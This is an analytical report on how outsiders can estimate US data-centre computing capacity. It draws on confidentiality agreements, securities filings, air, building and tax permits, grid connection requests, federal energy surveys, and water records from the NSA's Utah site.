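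Huangpu found at least eight confidentiality agreements that Pennsylvania officials had signed for data-centre projects, and most did not specify what counted as confidential. One between Amazon and a state cabinet secretary covered anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". An official who cannot tell what the agreement covers has an incentive to say nothing. Craig High, a township supervisor who refused to sign one, said officials could face a lawsuit for speaking and another for staying silent.

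Senior government officials have signed these agreements. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, personally signed one with Meta's data-centre subsidiary in April 2024, according to Type Investigations (2026). Meta is now developing a $50 billion campus in the state. Type Investigations (2026) also reports that the public did not know Amazon was behind a $12 billion project elsewhere in Louisiana until Landry announced it in February 2026. Danny McCormick, a state representative from the area, said in The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’* (2026) that he had not known either, and that officials didn't want "the little people" to find out until it was done.

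Susan Bourgeois, who leads Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that without the agreements "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". She says they also let the state bring more people into confidential talks. But officials in Louisiana's West Feliciana Parish attracted a $10 billion data centre without signing any, and put the water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract on the parish website. This shows that secrecy is not always necessary, though one project can't show that every developer would accept such terms. The parish's published power agreement is also far more useful than a press release for estimating capacity.

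Some governments have started to restrict nondisclosure agreements for data-centre projects. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor banned them at agencies under his control. By then, the state's House had voted 171 to 31 to limit a tax exemption to data centres that pledge not to use them, and the bill was awaiting action in the Senate. Microsoft has promised to stop using them with local governments. The public would learn of proposals earlier under these measures, but the measures would not force a company to disclose its chips or customers.

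### Physical attack and espionage

The security argument became much stronger in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports damage to two data centres in the Emirates and to sites in Bahrain. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Six months after the drone strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati availability zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail independently. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

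The strikes prove that data centres can be military targets and that the damage can last, but they are weaker evidence for keeping locations secret. A state that can launch drones across the Gulf can also buy satellite images, recruit informants or read the local press, and a large building cannot move. Physical protection and copies of the data elsewhere would help more than secrecy. The Emirates were considering underground data centres after the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the computer halls would protect them from drones, but it would also remove some of the evidence that outsiders now use to estimate capacity.

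Secrecy may work better against an attacker with few resources. In 2021 a Texas man, Seth Pendley, pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Someone like Pendley might give up if the address were hard to find, and might do more damage with a plan of the building's power connections. There is therefore a strong case for hiding such a plan, but a weak one for hiding the county, because an attacker can't tell from the county which wall or cable to target.

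A foreign intelligence service would gain from knowing which chips a site has, who rents them, how the network is arranged and where the guards are. Most of this is inside the building or in private contracts, and publishing the site's total power or water use would reveal little of it. But power figures help a rival estimate how much computing a company has. That puts the company at a commercial disadvantage, and sometimes its government at a strategic one, but it does not make the building easier to break into.

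### Planning, consent and public money

Grid planning is the most practical argument for disclosure. In August 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was considering requests to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand. About 90% came from data centres. Planners need to know which projects are real, but this mainly supports mandatory reporting to the grid operator, which can keep the information confidential. Publication adds a check on the operator, since residents and competing developers may notice a project with no land or a site listed twice.

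Even officials with legal powers can lack basic information. Texas had no complete contact list of data-centre operators when planners wanted to ask about water (Martin, 2026, *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*). The next month, the attorney general demanded water reports from 156 data centres (Waltens, 2026, *Paxton Demands Water Usage Reports From 156 Texas Data Centers*). A missing record in Texas may therefore mean that the state never collected it.

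Local consent requires publishing information about a data centre before the vote, while residents can still influence the decision. High said that by the time people found out about a project, it could have too much momentum to stop. Public money is another reason for openness. The Rapides Parish project gets a state sales-tax break on equipment, and taxpayers cannot judge whether that is a good bargain without knowing its terms and what the company promised in return. Neither purpose requires publishing engineering drawings or customer lists.

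### What secrecy protects when the building is visible from orbit

A large data centre is hard to hide once construction starts. Anyone with a recent satellite image can measure its halls and outdoor cooling equipment, provided governments and image sellers allow access. Keeping its location secret then mainly protects it from people who do not know where to look. Texas has 254 counties averaging more than 1,000 square miles each, so naming the county makes a search far easier. A foreign intelligence service has the resources to search the whole state, but a local newspaper or residents' group usually doesn't. Hiding the county may do more to obstruct public scrutiny than to stop a capable enemy.

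Secrecy is more effective before construction, when there is nothing to photograph. Nondisclosure agreements cover this period, when capacity has at most been announced or permitted. Secrecy is also effective at hiding what happens inside a finished building, including which chips it contains and who rents them. Sometimes even the developer does not yet know who the tenant will be. The lawyer for a proposed data centre in Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, told officials that several possible users were interested and that the developer would choose one after getting zoning approval. Banning nondisclosure agreements would not reveal the tenant in such cases, because no one has signed a lease.

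## What company filings and local permits show

Developers can keep a site's name and tenant secret for a long time, but publicly traded companies must report their finances to investors, and most builders need permits from state or local authorities. Securities filings usually give amounts of money but not locations, while permits describe the equipment at one address.

### Spending, commitments and leases

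Companies listed in the United States report every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a company that wants to list files a prospectus called an S-1. Three figures in these documents matter for data centres:

- Capital expenditure is what a company spends on property and equipment.
- Purchase commitments are contracts to buy something later, such as servers, electricity or cloud computing.
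- Leases not yet begun are signed leases on buildings or equipment that the landlord has not handed over.

Purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started do not appear on the balance sheet until the supplier or landlord delivers, so companies report them elsewhere in the filing, mostly in the notes.

| Company | Capital expenditure in 2026 | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun |
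|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $132.0 billion, January–September | $924.4 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion, July forecast for the year | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion |
| Microsoft | About $175 billion, July forecast for the year | No total in its July–September report | $329.1 billion |
| Anthropic | $0.5 billion, January–June | $265.6 billion | $321.4 billion |

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) takes the Alphabet and Meta commitments from filings for 30 September. Meta's spending forecast comes from Meta (2026), and BTW Media reports the Microsoft figures. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Microsoft's lease total and both Anthropic totals are as of 30 June.

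The purchase commitments don't reliably rank the companies, because the companies count them differently. Where prices or volumes can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Meta counts only the minimum. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, but Amazon leaves out orders it can generally cancel. Alphabet's total also includes content licences, and Meta's includes consumer hardware, which have little to do with data centres.

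Changes within one company are more informative. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note lists $182.9 billion in leases that had not yet begun as of 31 March, nearly double the total six months earlier.

Unstarted leases also give some indication of when capacity will be ready. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that a data-centre lease begins at handover, normally of a finished building with the power on. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together report about $1.3 trillion of unstarted leases, none of it for halls they can already use. Microsoft expects its own to begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034.

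Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets still in construction or assembly, more than its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026. Much of what a company has paid for may therefore not be operating yet.

### What companies may leave out

SEC rules require companies to disclose what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies must describe their material cash needs, including commitments for capital spending. They must also describe the location and general character of their principal properties, though they can do so collectively. They must file certain major contracts, but they can black out immaterial terms that they treat as confidential. Accounting rules require companies to disclose information about significant leases that have not begun, though they can give it as one total.

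These rules reveal less about a site when its owner is larger. A $10 billion lease would be about 3% of Microsoft's unstarted leases. Microsoft (2026) reports its results in three business segments, none of which corresponds to a place. The segment that includes its Azure cloud service, "Intelligent Cloud", had revenue of $137.8 billion in fiscal 2026. According to BTW Media, Microsoft does not disclose the locations, landlords or power supply behind its unstarted leases.

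Anthropic's S-1 shows how confusing the totals can be. The company left its overall commitment blank in the first version, on 26 October 2026. That day, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a total of $542–567 billion, including a $125–150 billion estimate for Google's AI chips that Anthropic had kept out of its table of commitments. A week later Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The next amendment raised it to $900.9 billion.

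EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts may oblige it to pay for capacity it does not use, so a payment would not prove that the chips are in use.

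Anthropic has far more computing capacity than its capital expenditure suggests, because other companies own most of the buildings and chips it uses. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", so a signed lease is not evidence that anyone has ordered chips for the building.

Suppliers sometimes disclose details that their customers leave out. SpaceX's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), names Anthropic as a customer at Colossus and Colossus II and gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. According to the filing, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the commitment is much less firm than the price suggests.

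One building can appear in three companies' filings, as capital expenditure for its landlord, a lease for a cloud company and a purchase commitment for the AI company that rents the chips. Adding the three amounts together would count the building three times.

### Converting money into megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for $12 billion. Dividing spending by the cost per gigawatt gives an estimate of capacity, but the result depends heavily on what the spending covers.

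| What $10 billion pays for | Cost per gigawatt | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| A complete data centre | $38 billion | 263 MW |
| Computing equipment only | $26 billion | 385 MW |
| Land, buildings and utility works only | $12 billion | 833 MW |

The same $10 billion can therefore mean three times as much capacity if it pays only for construction. But the resulting 833-megawatt building couldn't do any computing until somebody spent about $22 billion more on equipment. Press releases often use the phrase "investment in a data centre" for all of these sums.

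The capacity inferred from spending also depends on the type of megawatt. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so $10 billion would buy about 333 megawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion for a 1-gigawatt campus, it would buy about 244 megawatts.

Two filings and loan records allow a rough check of Epoch's figures. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, with two-thirds spent on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). That share is close to the 68% of cost that Epoch's model assigns to computing equipment. Converting the spending to capacity gives about 1.1 gigawatts for the quarter, which is probably too high for new AI capacity because Microsoft also buys ordinary servers and replaces old ones.

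The second check is of the model's price, $26 billion per gigawatt. In a separate analysis of Anthropic's financing, Epoch AI found roughly $35 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's AI chips and their systems. At the model's price, that sum would buy 1.35 gigawatts. If the order is close to 1 gigawatt, the model's price is about a quarter too low for these systems. Epoch uses one price for every chip type and year, although it acknowledges that real costs vary a lot with discounts, local wages and tax breaks.

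Accounting changes can also look like changes in construction. In July 2026 Microsoft said it would assume that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. As a result, more of its future leases will count as "operating leases", which companies leave out of capital expenditure. This lowered its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 by about $15 billion, but PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* quotes its finance chief, Amy Hood, saying that its investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. An outsider who converted the $15 billion into capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt would wrongly conclude that Microsoft had dropped nearly 400 megawatts.

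The conversion does not work for long-term rent. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in payments is spread over nearly two decades and includes electricity, services and several generations of chips. Dividing that total by $38 billion per gigawatt gives almost 24 gigawatts, far above the 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in Epoch's whole database.

Yearly rent per megawatt is a better way to estimate capacity from a contract's price. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of GPU capacity in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays SpaceX would rent about 1.3 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has only 946 megawatts of IT power, and SpaceX was also training its own Grok 5 model there. Either the older Colossus site supplies a large share of the capacity or SpaceX charges more than Nebius, but we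 can't tell which from the contract's price alone.

Even a perfect conversion of spending into capacity would not show where that capacity is. A company that spends $10 billion in a quarter may have built one campus or bought equipment for twenty, in several countries. An outsider needs a document about a specific site to connect the spending to it.

### Air permits and generator counts

Air-quality permits are usually the best place to start because they list engines individually. Suppose a permit covers 50 diesel backup generators of 3 megawatts each, or 150 megawatts in total. If four are spares, the other 46 can supply 138 megawatts of facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 115 megawatts of IT power, and dividing by 1.4 gives 99.

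Estimating a site's capacity from its backup generators assumes that they can run the whole site. If they cover only half the load, the site is twice as large as the estimate. Partial backup especially suits training, because a training run can save its progress and resume after a power cut. An operator might protect the cooling pumps and stored data but let the AI servers switch off. Underestimates are most likely at the largest AI sites, where partial backup is increasingly common.

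Generators that serve as the main power supply can cause the opposite error. Operators install more than they need so that the site keeps running when a unit fails. Nebius ordered 328 megawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for a US site, but the guaranteed output is about 250 megawatts. Using the installed figure would overstate the supply by almost a third.

A site may also change how it uses its generators. At Stargate Abilene, gas turbines are to power early training runs, then become backup once the grid connection proves reliable. Adding the turbines' capacity to that of the grid connection would then count much of the same demand twice. Analysts therefore need to state whether the generators are the main supply, the backup or a temporary substitute for the grid.

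Permits can also become outdated. At Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, the developers replaced a planned gas-turbine plant with fuel cells in April 2026, partly because of local opposition. Any earlier permit application for the turbines describes equipment they no longer plan to install.

### Building, water and tax records

Building permits can give floor area, the number of halls and sometimes the electrical design. Floor area alone is a poor guide to power because racks differ so much in how much they draw. Cooling specifications are a better guide. A permit document for Google's data centre in Omaha gives a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute to one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, which removes about 4.4 kilowatts of heat. The towers can therefore remove roughly 212 megawatts of heat.

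The site's IT power must be somewhat lower, because lights and power supplies also produce heat. Most of the water in the flow figure recirculates through the cooling system and only part of it evaporates, though the figure is easy to misread as water consumption.

Tax-abatement agreements, in which a local government gives up some property tax in return for investment, can identify the owner, the land and the promised spending. Epoch AI used one to study Crusoe's Goodnight site in Texas. The dollar figures can overstate a site's capacity, though. For Project Jupiter, Doña Ana County approved $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year tax abatement. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 4.3 gigawatts of IT power, but the planned fuel cells could supply at most 2.45 gigawatts to the whole facility, or about 1.8 to 2.0 gigawatts of IT power. The bond figure is a maximum,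 and it may include replacing the computers several times over 30 years.

Some states require so little paperwork that a short file doesn't indicate a site's size. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants, with no public notice or hearing. In Wyoming, some developers choose existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review.

### Cleanview's study of on-site power

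Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres and power projects, makes the most extensive use of these records. It identifies 59 US data centres whose developers plan to generate their own electricity, with about 90 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. By Cleanview's count, these sites make up more than a quarter of all planned US data-centre capacity.

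Thomas's team searched hundreds of permit documents, securities filings, utility filings and press releases to identify the equipment at each project. Air permits were especially useful because they often name the turbine model. At Meta's site in El Paso, for example, the plan for 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each adds up to the stated 366 megawatts. The team then used high-resolution satellite images to see whether construction of the power plant had started.

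| Status of the on-site power plant | Projects | Generating capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |

The most useful result is that the permitted plants had more than ten times the capacity of those operating or under construction. The gap exists partly because developers had announced 92% of the capacity only since the start of 2025. Some of the remaining projects will be built. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2027, and the width of that range shows that a permit is weak evidence of when a plant will open.

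The table counts power plants, so it doesn't show what stage each data centre has reached. Thomas also lists 7.8 gigawatts for 2027 as "under construction", but that figure covers projects where work has begun on any part of the data centre. At Stargate Frontier in Texas, five buildings were under construction while satellite images still showed no generating equipment.

The sample also leaves out data centres that rely on the grid, and it would miss a project with no announcement and no accessible permit. Three-quarters of the operating capacity is at xAI's two Colossus sites, where the company kept adding temporary turbines, so the operating total depends heavily on counting xAI's turbines correctly.

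### Government sites

A federal agency that builds for itself on federal land generally does not need local zoning or building permits. It is more likely to need air permits, because the Clean Air Act requires federal facilities to follow state and local pollution rules unless the President grants an exemption. The local permits that private developers need on federal land, such as for the planned Paducah and Savannah River campuses, depend on the lease and on whether the state or the federal government has legal authority over the land.

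Published budgets reveal less about intelligence agencies than about most other agencies. The US government publishes one yearly total for its National Intelligence Program, which is far too large for a single data centre to be visible in it. But construction money can still appear in military construction budgets, where Congress normally approves each project separately, with a place and a cost. Congress funded the National Security Agency's Utah Data Center this way, and the Army Corps of Engineers publicly awarded the main building contract in 2010 for about $1.2 billion.

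That contract allows a rough test of estimating capacity from construction spending at a secret agency's site. At $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, $1.2 billion would pay for 100 megawatts, about 50% more than the power demand of about 65 megawatts that journalists reported. The estimate is fairly close, given that the price is based on AI data centres built more than a decade later and that much of the Utah site is offices and support space.

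Contract notices can also show that a federal agency is expanding a site, for example when they cover generators, chillers or electrical work. Agencies normally have to advertise sizeable contracts and publish the awards, but they can skip a notice that would reveal classified information. Some notices give clues to what a facility is for, although many are too general to help.

When an agency rents computing, the cloud company may announce the total capacity. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI computing for US agencies, including in the parts of its cloud that handle secret and top-secret work. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure, so the announced spending and capacity are consistent. But the total is only announced capacity, spread over sites that Amazon did not name. SEC rules also prohibit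 companies from including classified information in their filings, so Amazon's filings are unlikely to give those details.

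## What electricity and water records show

Electricity and water records are some of the best evidence of operating capacity because utility meters measure what a data centre uses once it is running, while filings and permits mostly describe plans. Outsiders rarely get these records for a single site, so most public figures are totals for a company or a country, and many of those are model estimates rather than meter readings.

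### Who has the readings

The electric utility has the most detailed record. Its meter typically logs a large customer's demand about every 15 minutes. The monthly bill usually shows total energy use in megawatt-hours and the highest demand in any interval in megawatts. The grid operator measures the power flowing through major substations. State regulators receive the utility's forecasts and special contracts, often with the customer's name and prices blacked out. The city or water district has the water bills.

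Privately owned utilities normally treat a customer's usage as confidential, and open-records laws generally do not apply to them. Residents can request records from a city-owned utility, although many states exempt individual bills. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from the newspaper The Oregonian, arguing that it was a trade secret. The city gave up about a year later. Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water.

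Federal statistics do not show how much electricity individual data centres use, because the ten electricity surveys that EIA (2025) described go to the businesses that produce, deliver and sell power. A data centre's consumption is included in its utility's total sales. Companies' own reports often don't separate it either. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that most of the largest cloud companies publish one electricity figure for the whole organisation. Amazon's could include grocery stores and warehouses. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately.

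Accidents sometimes reveal more than routine reporting does. In July 2024 a voltage disturbance in Virginia caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators at once. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts, an average of 25 megawatts per data centre, and operators had to cut power plant output quickly. The drop is a direct measurement of the group's operating load, but it does not show how much each data centre was using. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert and urged grid companies to collect detailed information about computing loads, which suggests that even the people running the grid did not know enough about these customers.

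### Why connection requests overstate construction

Requests to connect to the grid are easier to find than meter readings, but their very large totals are a poor forecast of what will be built. A developer may ask several utilities to serve the same project and build wherever power is available first. Holding a place in the queue has cost little compared with building a data centre, and developers request enough power for the final phase plus a margin.

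Data centres have requested far more grid capacity in Texas alone than the whole country is forecast to need in 2030. They account for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts of connection requests in Texas, or roughly 427 gigawatts. Smith and colleagues forecast that all US data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of 74 gigawatts. If data centres use about half of their requested connections on average, the whole country would need some 148 gigawatts of connections. The Texas requests are nearly three times that. Some of them are for after 2030, but timing is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

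In July 2025 Ohio regulators approved a tariff under which large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The utility's data-centre requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the 17-gigawatt difference was probably speculative, though some developers may have taken real projects to a cheaper state. The tariff also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the remaining 13 gigawatts.

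Utilities have their own financial reason to accept optimistic forecasts. Regulators usually let them earn a return on the equipment they build, and higher expected demand can justify building more. Martucci lists this profit model among the obstacles to weeding out speculative projects. Real projects also run late, and according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, NERC has warned that connection delays complicate demand forecasts.

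Outsiders lack a record of what happens to each request for power. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy has argued for continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department wants this so that the right customers pay for new power plants. If grid operators published the results, outsiders could also calculate what share of requested megawatts becomes operating capacity.

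### The federal surveys

On 25 March 2026, the EIA announced three voluntary pilot surveys that would question data-centre companies directly (EIA, 2026). They covered Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia together with Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data centre in the relevant region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers, cooling and the site. Companies in Texas and Washington state would answer online, while staff would interview those in the Northern Virginia and DC area in person.

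The EIA's pilots were meant to find out which questions companies can answer well. They could not produce regional totals, because a company with twenty data centres could answer for just one. Senators had asked for compulsory reporting in a letter published by Senator Warren's office. The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April that the pilots were a necessary step towards it. EIA (2026) planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. The topics included PUE and on-site generation, although each company would get only some of the questions. The agency can publish research based on the answers, but Voltgrid News found no published results by late November.

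The proposal of 27 November 2026 would turn this work into a national survey, Form EIA-872, starting in 2027 and covering the previous year. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or nearly nine hours each. Comments are due by 26 January 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form. Voltgrid News reports that the notice contains no list of questions and leaves open whether companies would have to answer.

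The EIA would publish only aggregates because the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 restricts companies' answers to statistical purposes and exempts identifiable ones from freedom-of-information requests. An employee who leaked them could go to prison. These protections may persuade companies to answer honestly.

Aggregates could still improve estimates of individual sites. If the EIA published average PUE and capacity utilisation by region and type of facility, analysts could replace some of their assumptions with measurements.

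Accounts of the proposal mention neither an exemption for military and classified sites nor an arrangement for including them. The size threshold appears to apply to every US data centre, but officials could not put classified information on an ordinary survey form. The national total is therefore likely to omit secret sites unless the EIA makes separate arrangements with the agencies that run them, and readers could not tell from the total whether those sites were included.

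Edwards reports that Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced a bill in Congress in late October, the Data Center Oversight Act, that would require the EIA to publish information about existing and proposed data centres, including their owners and their energy and water use. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day.

Another measure is already law, in a wide-ranging economic act that Trump signed on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the act requires the EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, its yearly survey of the electricity industry. Utilities fill in that form, so it could capture a data centre whose owner ignored Form EIA-872. Its usefulness to outsiders will depend on whether the EIA publishes figures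 for individual sites or only a total for each utility.

According to 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load register. The requirement seems to apply to PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and may not extend to the rest of the country. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation has separately proposed reliability standards for data centres of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

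A register would help grid planners, but nothing so far suggests that the public could read it. Substantial sites could also fall below the threshold. A data centre with just under 50 megawatts of facility power would have about 36 to 42 megawatts of IT power, enough for roughly 25,000 to 29,000 H100s.

### Reporting in Texas and the European Union

*Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that only 28 companies, representing 92 facilities at various stages of development, had replied to the state's water and energy survey by June 2026. That was less than a third of the companies surveyed, which implies that the Public Utility Commission had contacted at least 85, though it was unclear how many surveys it had sent. Brad Buckley, a state representative, said that bad data would produce a bad study.

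Buckley is right to worry, and a larger sample would not necessarily help, because a company with efficient cooling has more reason to answer a question about water than one that drains a local aquifer. If officials multiplied the average answer by the number of data centres in Texas, they could seriously underestimate water use. The survey is better evidence about the 92 facilities than about the state. According to Martinez and Goldenstein's report on the commission's October lawsuit, the commission also wants to withhold each facility's county.

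The European Union has gone further by making reporting mandatory under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, half the threshold the EIA has proposed, must report their installed IT power, energy use and water use every year, so officials can compare capacity with consumption at the same site. The first reports were due in September 2024.

The public gets much less. The directive called for publication, except of trade secrets, but the detailed rules adopted in 2024 keep individual sites' figures confidential and provide for public totals only by country and for the whole EU. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, whereas the American proposal leaves open whether it would cover dedicated military sites. A commercial building that rents some of its space to a defence ministry would still have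 to report, but its figures would not show the ministry's share separately.

### The Berkeley estimate

The US government doesn't have a full set of meter readings, so it relies on a model for its national figures. The Congressional Research Service uses Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate that data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, consumed about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 4.4% of US electricity. In the laboratory's June 2026 update, Smith and colleagues forecast 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, which would be 11.8%.

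The team started with market data on server and chip shipments. Smith and colleagues name Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation as their data suppliers. The team added up the shipments and subtracted machines that had reached the end of their assumed lives to get the number in place each year. They then multiplied the number of each type of server by its average power draw, which depends on how busy it is and how much power it uses when idle. Finally, they added storage, networking, cooling and electrical losses, using simulations of different building types and climates to estimate cooling.

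The team also changed its assumptions one at a time to find out which mattered most.

| Assumption changed | US data-centre use in 2030 | Difference from main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None (main forecast) | 649 TWh | – |
| Fewer installations of computing equipment | 578 TWh | −11% |
| More specialised graphics chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI chips retired sooner | 590 TWh | −9% |
| AI servers busier and drawing more when idle | 782 TWh | +20% |
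| Low combination | 521 TWh | −20% |
| High combination | 843 TWh | +30% |

The low and high combinations correspond to 9.5% and 15.3% of US electricity. These scenarios have no stated probabilities, so the true figure could fall outside that range. The assumption about how hard the AI servers work changes the result most. Shipment data cannot show how hard they work, but meter readings from a few dozen representative sites could narrow the uncertainty considerably.

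The Berkeley estimate also cannot serve as an independent check on shipment data, because it is calculated from that data. If a market-research company counted 10% too many AI servers entering the United States because some went abroad or sat in warehouses, the model would include electricity for servers that were not running in the country. The electricity estimate could then match the shipment total even though both were too high. Metered sales to data centres would provide an independent check, which is a strong argument for Form EIA-872 even if the EIA never publishes a figure for a single building.

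### Water bills from the NSA's Utah data centre

The best-known attempt to keep utility records from revealing a secret site's capabilities concerned the National Security Agency's data centre in Bluffdale, near Salt Lake City. The agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had never hidden the building's location. Nate Carlisle, a reporter at The Salt Lake Tribune, requested the centre's water records under Utah's open-records law, but the city of Bluffdale, which supplied the water, refused to release them.

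Carlisle appealed to Utah's State Records Committee. David Sherman, an NSA official, argued in a letter to the committee that someone could use the water figures to work out the site's computing power, and from that how much intelligence the agency was collecting. In 2014 the committee ruled for the newspaper, and Bluffdale released the records.

Sherman's argument has two steps, and only part of the first is sound. Water use gives some indication of power use at a site cooled by evaporation, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves as heat. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Cooling towers also drain some water to prevent mineral buildup. If that takes a quarter of the supply, each megawatt of heat requires about 12,800 gallons a day.

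At that rate, a site drawing the reported 65 megawatts would need about 830,000 gallons of water a day. Before the site opened, press reports put its expected water use at up to 1.7 million gallons a day, enough to remove the heat from about 133 megawatts. Anyone who estimated the site's power from that water figure would have got about twice the reported demand, probably because the figure was a maximum with a generous margin.

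The actual bills showed the site using several million gallons in a busy month, far less than the 51 million or so it would have used at 1.7 million a day. Each million gallons in a month corresponds to roughly 2.6 megawatts of average heat, so the bills suggest about 10 to 20 megawatts. This estimate is rough because offices and landscaping also use water, and cool weather reduces the need for evaporation.

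One explanation is that much of the site was not yet running. In October 2013 The Wall Street Journal reported that repeated electrical failures had destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year. The bills fit that explanation, but they would also fit a site running with half-empty halls. They were evidence of operating capacity at the time, but almost no evidence of what the NSA could eventually install.

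The second step of Sherman's argument, from computing power to the amount of intelligence collected, is much weaker. The same megawatt can run processors that break codes or disks that store telephone records. In 2013 Forbes published two experts' estimates of the site's storage, based on its floor plans. One was below 3 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and the other was about 12. The experts differed by a factor of four even with floor plans, so a water bill could not show how much intelligence the agency had.

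The NSA could reasonably reply that a foreign intelligence service would combine the bills with other information, and that several years of bills could reveal an expansion. A sustained rise in summer water use would suggest that new equipment had started up, and the agency might not want a rival to know when. But the records committee was dealing with a large, publicly funded building in a dry state, where residents had their own reasons to ask about water.

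Carlisle's success also depended on favourable conditions. He knew where the site was, a city supplied the water, and the towers cooled by evaporation. The electricity came from Rocky Mountain Power, a private company that the open-records law did not cover. At a secret site with its own well and air-cooled chillers, a reporter might have found no records to request.

### On-site power, shared meters and unused capacity

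Data centres with their own power plants may buy little or no electricity from the grid. Utility sales then understate their consumption, and Cleanview's 59 projects suggest that this will become more common. Federal data may not fill this gap, because the EIA's main inventory of generators covers plants connected to the grid and can miss a site that runs entirely off the grid.

Gas delivery records can sometimes fill this gap. Interstate pipeline companies must post the volumes scheduled at their delivery points, and analysts use these data to follow gas-export terminals. A plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 20,000 million British thermal units of gas a day to produce 100 megawatts. An outsider could estimate power output this way for a data centre with its own delivery point, but not for one that buys from a local gas company. Pipelines that stay within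 one state, which are common in Texas, do not have to post the same information.

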